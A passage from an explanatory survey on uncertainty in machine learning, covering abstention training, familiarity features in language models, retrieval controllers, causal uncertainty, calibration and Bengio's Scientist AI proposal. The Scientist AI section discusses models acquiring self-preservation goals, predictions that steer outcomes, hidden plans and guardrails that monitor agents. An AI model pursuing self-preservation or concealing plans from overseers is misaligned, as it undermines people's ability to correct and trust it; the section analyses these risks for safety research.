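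He and colleagues traced the failure to a routine step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group abstain and half are wrong. At a target of 0.5 their rewards are 0 and −1, and at 0.9 they are 0 and −9. After the division, the abstentions get +1 and the wrong answers get −1 in both cases, so the target makes no difference. It affects the result only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

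Their method, RLEC, omits the division. Rewards at high targets then become so large that they can dominate training. A wrong answer at a target of 0.99, for example, would lose 99 points. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards for a target p by (1 − p)ᵇ, which doesn't affect whether answering is worthwhile. The exponent b rises from 0 to 1 during training. When He and colleagues kept it at 0, the share of abstentions fluctuated sharply, and when they kept it at 1, the model failed to distinguish the targets.

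For a four-billion-parameter model tested on eight benchmarks, raising the user's accuracy target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. The model therefore learned to respond to the target, although at 0.9 its average accuracy still fell short. On competition mathematics, as the target rose, the model at first gave many fewer wrong answers while the proportion of questions it answered correctly hardly changed, so it was mostly withholding wrong answers.

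RLEC is closely related to the method of Damani and colleagues. At the end of RLEC's training, the reward at target p is y − p, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model with confidence c answers at every target up to c, its total reward over all targets is ∫(y − p)dp from 0 to c, or cy − c²/2. This is half of y − (c − y)², the reward Damani and colleagues use, which combines correctness with a Brier term. Training with their reward is therefore equivalent to testing the model at every target at once.

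The table compares three versions of a 30-billion-parameter model. The shortfall is how far, on average, accuracy on answered questions falls below the target. For a target accuracy of p, the score is 1 − p for a right answer, −p for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and these scores are averaged over the targets. For the method of Damani and colleagues, an outside rule imposed abstention whenever the model's stated confidence was below the target.

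| Training | Accuracy without abstention | Shortfall | Score, all questions | Score, competition maths | Score, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 | −0.169 | −0.309 |
| Damani and colleagues | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 | 0.096 | −0.311 |
| RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 | 0.091 | −0.132 |

Both methods reduced overconfidence without making the model noticeably less accurate. RLEC had the better overall score here, but the method of Damani and colleagues scored better with the four-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214). That model had a shortfall of 0.090, worse than the 0.049 from ordinary training. This may be an artefact of the measure. A shortfall of exactly 0.090 appears on four of the eight benchmarks, and would result if the model never stated a confidence of 90% and the calculation counted its accuracy at that target as zero. In these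 tests, the model trained with Damani and colleagues' method also stated confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so no outside rule could distinguish a target of 0.82 from one of 0.88.

Both methods fail on SimpleQA, shown in the last column. It asks for obscure facts, and these models know fewer than one in ten of them. Even RLEC scored below zero, the score of a model that always abstains. On mathematics, both methods turned a negative score into a positive one. He and colleagues suggest that the models can often solve mathematical problems, which gives them solvable and unsolvable cases to tell apart, whereas errors on SimpleQA mostly come from missing facts. Users are most likely to need an "I don't know" when the model lacks the fact they asked for.

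### Familiarity inside ordinary models

A language model could decline to answer questions about obscure facts if it could detect that a name was rare in its training data. Ordinary models carry such a signal without being designed to. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands, and a single feature is often easier to interpret than a single unit. They sorted films, songs, cities and basketball players by whether the model could recall facts about them. Some features became active for known names of every type, and others for unknown names.

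They then changed these features while the chat version of the model was answering. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made it refuse questions about famous people, and strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about people who do not exist. The features came from the base model, which had not been trained to refuse, so chat training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to refusal.

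*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes such a connection in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features are active by default. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it replied that Batkin plays chess.

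The same circuit can produce false answers without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, but the model had no reliable memory of his papers. Familiarity with a name is only a rough sign that the model can answer correctly, and it is likely to fail most often for people and places that are well known for something other than what the user asks about.

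### Letting uncertainty choose the action

Some designers connect an uncertainty signal to the model's behaviour on purpose, and give it more choices than answering or declining. Ruffenach (2026), in *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models*, uses a model with variational neurons, which draw random hidden values each time they run. For each input, a controller combines three measurements from repeated runs:

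U = 0.4 × entropy + 0.4 × mutual information + 0.2 × flip rate

The flip rate is how often the top prediction changes between runs. Each measurement is first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If confidence is below 20%, the controller adds 0.1 to U. It answers directly when U is low. As U rises, it runs the model more times, then retrieves extra context, and finally abstains. Ruffenach sets the thresholds between these actions using held-out examples.

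The variational model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.033, against 0.079 for a matching model without random neurons. Ruffenach's earlier comparisons had mixed results, so this adds some support for the design but isn't conclusive. The controller answered 180 of 200 test items and got 17.8% of those right. Low accuracy is normal when predicting the next token of a story, but the abstentions were not very selective. Accuracy was 16.0% if abstentions count as failures, so at best the controller declined only 20 items that the model would almost always have got wrong.

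Ruffenach also reports a positive utility of 0.105, defined as accuracy minus 0.02 times the average cost of the actions. A positive value alone does not show that the controller helped. Answering every item directly has an average cost of 1, and the same model's accuracy on validation data was 16.6%. If that accuracy held for the 200 test items, the utility without any controller would be 0.166 − 0.02 = 0.146. With these action costs, the extra runs and retrieval would then have lowered utility.

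Das and Roy (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, apply the idea to a model with access to stored documents. Many such systems search their documents for every question, which takes time and can bring in misleading text. Their controller, MARTA, sits on top of a frozen language model and decides whether to search:

1. It measures the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and the variance of the model's last internal state.
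2. It combines these three numbers with the internal state itself, so that the result reflects both the question and how uncertain the model is.
3. It compares this result with short summaries of the available documents and gives each document a score.
4. It retrieves the best document, unless a learned score for "no retrieval" is high enough.

MARTA is trained on questions, each paired with the document that answers it and with others that share its vocabulary but don't help. It rejected 87.6% of such misleading documents, compared with 21.8% for a router that only measured similarity. The language model stays frozen, so the uncertainty is added after that model is trained, although it changes the whole system's behaviour.

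Das and Roy tested whether the controller used the uncertainty measurements by setting all three to zero. Its routing performance, or how well it chose whether to retrieve, fell from 91.5% to 54.2%. They attribute the whole 37-point difference to the model's awareness of its own uncertainty. This probably overstates the effect, because the controller was never trained to handle inputs that are all zero. In a fairer test, they removed only the entropy and retrained the controller, which scored 76.4%. Removing the internal state instead gave 81.2%, and removing the gap between the top two tokens gave 88.5%. The entropy was the most useful single input, since removing it lowered performance by about 15 points, but a controller retrained without it could make up much of the loss using the other two.

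MARTA takes 12 milliseconds and avoids a 450-millisecond search for about 38% of questions. That makes the average question about 1.5 times as fast, but the paper's introduction claims a 3.7-fold increase in throughput. On questions that require combining several facts, MARTA scored 68.4%, compared with 88.1% for a system that always searches. Das and Roy found that the uncertainty signal became unreliable after about three steps of reasoning, when the model could be confident but still need a document.

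MARTA also has no way to decline to answer. In one of Das and Roy's examples, a user asks the system to explain "the function defined above" when there is no function above. The model is uncertain and no document helps, so the controller chooses not to retrieve, which they describe as choosing silence. But without retrieval, the language model answers from its own weights, so the user may still get an answer even though the controller has detected that neither the model nor the documents contain it.

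## Can one system have all three properties?

Das and Roy's controller connected a model's uncertainty to the decision to search for documents. A system with all three properties would have to connect its uncertainty, its causal knowledge and its decision about whether to answer. Several designs connect two of these, and one proposal, Scientist AI, is meant to connect all three.

### Causal structure with uncertainty

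A Bayesian neural network usually starts from a prior that has nothing to do with the inputs, such as a normal distribution over each weight. Rohekar, Novik and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Uncertainty by Learning a Hierarchy of Deep Neural Connections*, argue that such a prior can make a network generalise too freely to unfamiliar inputs. Their design, BRAINet, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, learns from the inputs alone how the neurons should connect:

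1. The algorithm starts with a graph that links every pair of input features. It draws a random resample of the training data and removes the link between any two features that are independent in it.
2. It splits the remaining graph into groups of features and tests again within each group. It now checks whether two features are independent once a third is known, then once two others are known, and so on until it can remove no more links.
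3. It repeats every stage with several resamples, which can lead to different graphs. This produces a tree of alternative causal structures, each with a score for how well it fits the data.
4. Each structure determines which inputs a layer of neurons can draw on. Alternative structures become alternative sub-networks that share some of their layers.
5. To make a prediction, the system samples one branch at each fork of the tree, runs the resulting sub-network, and averages the outputs over many such runs.

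The system picks a branch with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the branch's score, so if one of two branches scores a point higher, the system picks it 73% of the time. With less training data, the algorithm finds more distinct structures and the predictions vary more, as they should if their spread reflects epistemic uncertainty. Rohekar and colleagues report significantly better calibration and out-of-distribution detection than the best methods of the time.

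The arrows in these graphs connect input features, which were single pixels in the calibration experiments. Changing one pixel in a photograph does not change its neighbours, so the graph describes which features vary together but does not let the network answer questions about interventions.

Twin networks do estimate the effect of an intervention. A shared encoder turns a person's features into an internal representation, and two output heads predict the outcome with and without treatment. The difference is the estimated effect, provided that the usual back-door conditions hold. Doyle (2025), in *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks*, uses Monte Carlo dropout to find out which part of the network the uncertainty comes from. The law of total variance splits the variance of a prediction Y exactly:

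Var(Y) = Var(average of Y for each encoder mask) + average of Var(Y within each encoder mask)

Here a mask is one random choice of units to switch off. The first term comes from the encoder and the second from the heads. Doyle approximates the two terms by running the network with dropout in the encoder only and then in the heads only. On one simulated dataset, the two parts added up almost exactly to the total. High encoder variance is meant to suggest that the person is unlike those in the training data, so researchers should recruit more people like that person. High head variance suggests that researchers should collect more outcomes from the kinds of people already in the data.

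The table shows how well each measure ranked people by the actual error in their estimated effect, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. The first three rows use simulated data, and the last uses records of real twins from which Doyle drew a biased sample.

| Data | Encoder | Heads | Total | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong shift | 0.53 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Moderate shift | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
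| Mild shift | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Twins | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 | not reported |

Encoder variance beat total variance under strong and moderate shift, but not under mild shift or on the twins. An ordinary ensemble was far better under strong shift and nearly useless otherwise. None of the variances was much better than chance at flagging unfamiliar people, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.62. The experiments did not test whether collecting the recommended data reduces the error. Doyle's formula for the uncertainty of the effect adds the variances of the two outcomes and ignores their covariance. If dropout in the shared encoder moves both predictions up by the same amount, the estimated effect stays the same, but the formula counts the movement twice.

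Even a perfect experiment cannot show both outcomes for the same person, so individual effects remain uncertain. Suppose 70% of treated patients recover and 40% of untreated ones do. The share who recover only because of the treatment could be anything from 30%, if it harms nobody, to 60%, if it helps everyone who would not have recovered without it. Data from more patients would make the two recovery rates more precise, but the range from 30% to 60% would remain. Causal EpiNets, a 2026 design, bounds individual effects with epinets, the add-on networks whose random input imitates an ensemble.

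### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. They were concerned that a model trained to imitate people or win their approval may acquire unintended goals, such as self-preservation. The proposed system's world model would generate theories to explain data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty. Scientists could use the system for research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the harm an AI agent's next action might cause.

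Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposal a mathematical form. The central component, the Predictor, approximates a Bayesian posterior. Its hypotheses about the world are structural causal models, and it can assess statements about its own predictions, so in theory the design has all three properties.

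The first stage rewrites the training data. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. A false statement about physics on a flat-Earth website thus becomes the true statement that the website made this claim in 2025. Whether the claim itself is true is a hidden variable, which the Predictor has to estimate. Bayes' rule gives

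odds that the claim is true = prior odds × P(source says it | true) / P(source says it | false)

If a source is four times as likely to make a claim when it is true as when it is false, seeing the source make the claim raises its probability from 50% to 80%. If flat-Earth websites would publish the same text whatever the Earth's shape, that ratio is 1, and even a million copies of the text leave the probability unchanged. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary language model, which would learn to repeat the flat-Earth claim if such text flooded the internet.

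Bengio and colleagues list requirements for this stage but give no algorithm, and their examples are looser than their rule. They count "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds the example that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Scientists established both by weighing a lot of evidence rather than by a single measurement or a proof. Someone will therefore have to decide which conclusions to trust, and if a false statement is marked as a fact, the Predictor would treat it as certain.

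### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor Q takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). For example, it might give a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on a certain date. Its target is the posterior that combines the data with a broad prior over causal models, favouring those with short descriptions. Training has to minimise an objective that is zero only when Q matches this posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues state the conditions this objective must meet but give no complete formula for it. The Predictor would start from random weights, not from an existing language model.

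To separate chance from ignorance, a user could ask the Predictor how its forecast would change after one more observation, much as Johnson and colleagues did with pairs of answers. A large change would indicate ignorance.

The design also defines a form of caution. At a level of 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior assigns it less than 90%, and a similar rule applies near zero. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become rare with enough training. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask, from which the result follows in a few lines. The result also offers no protection when misleading data make the posterior itself overconfident.

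A second trained network, the Explainer, proposes hidden causes that might bear on a question. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory will close, and the Explainer suggests considering whether the newspaper checks its stories. The Predictor thinks there is a 70% chance that it does. It gives the closure a probability of 90% if the newspaper checks its stories and 50% if it does not. By the law of total probability,

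P(closure) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

If the Predictor gives 60% when asked directly, at least one of its four numbers must differ from the posterior, and the training objective penalises the mismatch. Averaging over hidden causes can also improve on a quick direct answer, and the user can inspect the list of causes as an explanation. Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a Predictor that answered 50% to all four questions would pass this check.

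Whenever the data contain a claim, the Explainer must include "the claim is true" among the hidden causes. This trains the Predictor to estimate what is true, even on subjects where the data contain only people's claims.

### The guardrail

Designers describe a harm H in words. Before the system releases an answer q, it asks the Predictor how likely H is if it releases q and how likely H is if it releases nothing. It withholds the answer if

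logit P(H | do(release q)) − logit P(H | do(release nothing)) ≥ α

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds and α is a threshold that the designers choose. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and then estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm. If the chance of harm would otherwise be 1%, the log-odds rise by about 3.7, and the system returns "noprediction".

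The guardrail abstains for a different reason than SelectiveNet or the IDK token. It may withhold an answer because it is dangerous, even if the Predictor gives it a high probability. When the Predictor is uncertain, it outputs a probability far from both 0 and 1, which the user can read as "unknown". The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe, so it would need changes before being used for something like storm warnings.

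### Training that ignores consequences

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast of failure is below 50%, and a 99% chance otherwise, because a high forecast makes customers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be accurate once published. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the first and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second. Training that rewarded accuracy after publication would therefore favour the 99% forecast, even though publishing it makes the bank much more likely to fail.

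To prevent this, the Predictor trains on a fixed dataset. The training objective, the weight updates and the choice among saved versions must not depend on what happens after the system releases its predictions. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. A company that kept whichever version its users liked best would break this rule. Observations made after release may enter a later training run, but only as ordinary data.

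The Predictor must still learn to forecast consequences, because the guardrail depends on those forecasts. During training it answers questions such as "How likely is the bank to fail if the system publishes 99%?", and no error signal passes back through the published number. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem. In the bank example, the Predictor would identify both 5% and 99% as self-consistent. The scaffold, which is ordinary code outside the network, would then choose between them by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

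Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. If two futures can be swapped throughout the model without changing the past or any prior probability, the swap must also leave the Predictor's answers unchanged. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and a forecast of a move to the right makes that move more likely. Each future has an equally probable mirror image, so any pull that the forecasts exert towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. The Predictor therefore cannot steer the marker to +5 from everywhere on the line. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. The exact posterior meets this definition, but so does a useless Predictor that gives the same answer to every question. They leave the relation between the mathematical definition and the practical rule about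 training signals for future work.

### The safety bound

Training passes through many imperfect Predictors on the way to the posterior, and some of them might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a fixed limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, sorts Predictors into narrow bands of training loss and uses two numbers:

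- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training.
- C is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band.

At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because the share of dangerous Predictors is at most C × R in each band, so the average over all bands cannot be higher. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is just algebra once one grants that C exists. The safety case therefore depends on whether C × R is small, which they argue but have not measured.

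They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail monitoring a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users to harm them all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

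The weak point of this example is its assumption of independence, because a network makes all 10,000 judgements with the same weights. Suppose that 1% of Predictors never learned that flattery can harm a vulnerable person. Each might approve all 10,000 replies, which would make about 1% of Predictors dangerous. Bengio and colleagues recognise the general problem in an appendix, saying that their estimate can collapse if harmful errors coincide with common ways that networks of similar loss differ.

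They expect C to be small because training receives no signal about consequences. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if they shared some feature that the training algorithm responds to. Researchers could look for such features. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would disprove a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Sampling also helps little in the bands that matter most, since a network with random weights almost never has a low loss.

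The theorem measures harm by the posterior's estimates rather than by actual outcomes, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, neither the guardrail nor the definition of "dangerous" accounts for it. The theorem also assumes that the guardrail keeps the total risk within the limit if the Predictor is perfect. Checking answers one at a time does not guarantee this, even with a perfect Predictor. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the total rise would be 10, enough to turn a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%.

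The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, attacks through malicious inputs, agents built on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact. Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result that needs no assumption about the size of C. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so its guardrail becomes as safe as the posterior's. This result does not cover any Predictor that training produces before that point.

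### Objections and replies

Outside mathematics and formal science, most text consists of claims, so the Predictor may not learn what a question about facts means in those areas. Bengio and colleagues reply that one underlying fact often explains many claims. For example, a drug's real effect would explain reports by doctors in several countries, so a model that includes the effect can describe the data more briefly than one that treats each report separately. They present this as an assumption and suggest ways to test it, such as rephrasing or translating a question and checking that the answer stays the same. The argument is weaker where many people share a misconception, because the misconception also explains many claims.

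A network might also hold beliefs that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of finding these beliefs "eliciting latent knowledge." Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must put its reasoning into words and the Predictor checks each step, so a hidden plan would have to appear in the explanations or cause a pattern of errors. They concede that this is only a partial solution, because some internal representations may not correspond to any sentence.

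Critics also doubt that the system would be useful, since companies want agents that act. Bengio replied in an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that an honest predictor could choose actions if someone asked it which action would achieve a goal safely. The published theorem does not cover such agents, but Bengio said he was extending the mathematics to them. Wiblin also doubted that the approach would be more capable than current methods, because if it were, companies would be investing in it. Bengio replied that companies are too focused on short-term competition to try something different.

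Scientist AI may also arrive too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a version on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Bengio replied that the stakes justify trying even without a guarantee of success. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as only one part of a larger system that would still need independent verification and operational controls.

Only experiments can settle most of these disputes, and the 2026 paper reports none. LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI, although Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is testing components at increasing scale. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for this work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

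### Coherence without special training

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether seven recent language models already obey the law of total probability. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives the accuracy of careful sources (85%) and careless ones (55%), along with how often each source was right in the past. In separate conversations, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one newspaper is careful or careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers satisfy the law, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

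Other items involved machine faults or chains of claims about invented people and companies. Some items stated every probability, while others used words such as "usually". Potash measured incoherence by the residual, the difference in log-odds between the direct answer and the one calculated from the parts. The least coherent model had an average residual of 0.37, equivalent to answering 71% when the parts give 78%. The most coherent model averaged 0.08, equivalent to answering 76.6% when the parts give 78%.

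Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate answers that change with the wording from inconsistencies that persist across wordings. The table gives log-odds except in the last column. The error is the gap between the direct answer and the true probability.

| Model | Average residual | Persistent part | Noise from rewording | Error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
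| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The persistent part is a root-mean-square over fewer questions, so a few large inconsistencies can raise it above the average residual, as they did for DeepSeek. The persistent part was clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Gemini and GLM had the same average residual, but GLM's came mostly from unstable answers, which averaging over several attempts would reduce. Gemini's inconsistencies largely remained when the questions were reworded, and they differed from question to question, so no single correction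 would remove them.

All the models were nearly coherent on source and machine-fault items that gave every number. The largest residuals came from chains of claims described only in words, where Gemini's averaged 0.64 and Haiku's 0.80. Longer reasoning did not help. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and when one model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its answer was no more coherent.

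Less coherent answers were also less accurate. Within each model, the rank correlation between residual and error was between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was two to five times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Hard questions probably also raise both the residual and the error. The residual is still useful as a warning, because we can calculate it without knowing the right answer.

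A warning does not show which answer to trust, because the probability calculated from the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Always using the calculated probability would make these models coherent on a given question, but not generally more accurate. Scientist AI's averaging over hidden causes would therefore help only if training also made the Predictor's estimates of the parts accurate.

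The causal items gave the models a table of batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some quickly. The models had to estimate directly what share would keep their capacity if a technician charged them all slowly, and also give the probabilities needed to calculate that share with the back-door formula. The direct and calculated answers agreed almost perfectly in 68 of 70 comparisons. In one of the other two, DeepSeek's direct answer was 67.35%, the share among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, instead of the correct 60.5%. In the other, GLM made the same kind of mistake about fast charging. Both models had every part of the calculation right, but their direct answers treated an intervention as an observation. The items stated that the production line was the only common cause, so they did not test whether the models could work out the causal graph.

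GPT and Opus were within about two percentage points of coherence on average, so special training does not seem necessary for consistent answers to short questions like these. The case for building in coherence is stronger when a system combines many judgements, because the persistent inconsistencies in several other models would carry over into the result. It is also stronger for rare events, which a guardrail has to judge. Potash used only questions whose main probabilities were between 10% and 90%. For a harm with a true probability of 1%, an estimate of 0.1% is less than one percentage point too low but is off by 2.3 in log-odds, which could be enough for the guardrail to release a dangerous answer.

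## Do built-in uncertainty estimates beat those added afterwards?

Some of the language models in Potash's tests gave nearly coherent probabilities without any special training. Similarly, an engineer can often correct an ordinary network's confidence by fitting a single number after training. Building in uncertainty takes more work, since Bayesian networks and SNGP need a new loss or architecture, and ensembles need several training runs. The extra work is worthwhile only if it makes the estimates more reliable, especially on data unlike the training set.

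### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

An engineer runs the finished network on held-out examples and picks the temperature T with the lowest log loss. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 67% at T = 1, 51% at T = 2 and 87% at T = 0.5. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the corrections they tried, and often the most effective.

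Some corrections are more flexible than temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and isotonic regression fits a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. Hekler and colleagues found that, on ordinary ImageNet photographs, isotonic regression calibrated all six of their image models better than temperature scaling did. But a correction flexible enough to change a model's answers can also make them worse. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of dozens of these methods, therefore measures both the reduction in calibration error and any loss of predictive performance.

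The same temperature T applies to every input, so no value of T can correct both overconfidence on blurred photographs and underconfidence on sharp ones. If the held-out set contains no blurred photographs, they have no effect on the fitted T.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. To get 90% coverage with the common "split" version, an engineer goes through these steps:

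1. Set aside n labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct class.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, output every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 examples, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the output includes every class with a probability of at least 20%. A photograph with 67% for "cat", 24% for "dog" and 9% for "fox" therefore gets the set {cat, dog}.

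The guarantee rests on a counting argument. If the new example is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, then the score of the new example's correct class is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a bad network, although a bad network will produce large sets.

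Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If the camera moves to a foggy place and the network gives the correct class less than 20% probability on 40 of every 100 photographs, coverage drops to 60% while the threshold stays at 0.8. The drop may not show up as larger sets, because a network that becomes confident in wrong answers will output sets containing a single wrong class.

Even without a shift in the data, 90% coverage is an average over all inputs. In *probly*, Hofman and colleagues tested this on microscope images of mouse bone, each with about 15 expert labels. Overall coverage was 90.0%, but the prediction set covered at least 90% of the experts' labels for only 74% of the images. A different score raised this share to 79% but increased the average set size from 1.46 to 1.82 classes out of three.

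Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Post-Hoc Split-Point Self-Consistency Verification*, add that conformal prediction does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and they try to estimate both after training. For a model that predicts a quantity, they train a small extra network to estimate the average size of the model's error overall, when it predicts too high, and when it predicts too low. If the model predicts the true mean, the overall average must equal the harmonic mean of the other two. For example, a prediction that is 1 too high three times out of four must be 3 too low the fourth time. The average error and the harmonic mean of 1 and 3 are then both 1.5. A mismatch suggests that the model is wrong. Zhao and Chen report that their method matched or beat several leading methods with little extra computation, although it does not guarantee coverage.

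### How researchers test confidence

The most common test of robustness corrupts photographs with blur, noise or similar damage at five levels of severity. The correct labels don't change, so researchers can plot accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) against severity. But artificial damage may not resemble the changes a model is exposed to in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, instead used natural shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner. Natural shifts often change several things at once. In their chest X-ray data, the scanner, the patients and the frequency of disease all changed, so we can't tell from the results which change affected calibration.

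Tests of out-of-distribution detection are meant to use images from classes the model wasn't trained on, but some older test sets turned out to include objects from the training classes. For NINCO, a newer set, 5,879 images were inspected one by one to exclude anything from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Researchers also let the network skip the questions it is least confident about and plot its accuracy on the rest. The area under this curve summarises the result, but it depends on the network's overall accuracy as well as the quality of its confidence estimates. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh found that evidential networks were the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but lost this advantage in the area under the curve because they made more errors overall.

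ECE can hide miscalibration when its groups cover a wide range of confidence. Suppose a network gives 500 answers at 85% confidence, of which 95% are right, and 500 at 95% confidence, of which 85% are right. If one group covers everything from 80% to 100%, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the group at 90% gives an ECE of 0.10. Very small groups can make even a perfectly calibrated network look miscalibrated. Among ten answers at 80% confidence, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10 between confidence and accuracy.

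A constant forecast can also have an ECE of zero, as the network that gave every answer 70.8% confidence did. The Brier score reveals this fault, because it splits into three parts, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, explain:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is the score from giving the overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer. Resolution measures how much the forecasts separate easier cases from harder ones, and reliability measures miscalibration. For the same 1,000 answers with confidences of 90% and 60%, uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability is 0.207 − 0.008 + 0.009 = 0.208. Giving the overall accuracy every time makes both resolution and reliability zero, so that forecast is calibrated but uninformative.

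### Growing corruption

Ovadia and colleagues compared temperature scaling with Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and ensembles of ten networks. An ensemble is a borderline case of built-in uncertainty because each member is an ordinary network, but measuring their disagreement requires training more than one.

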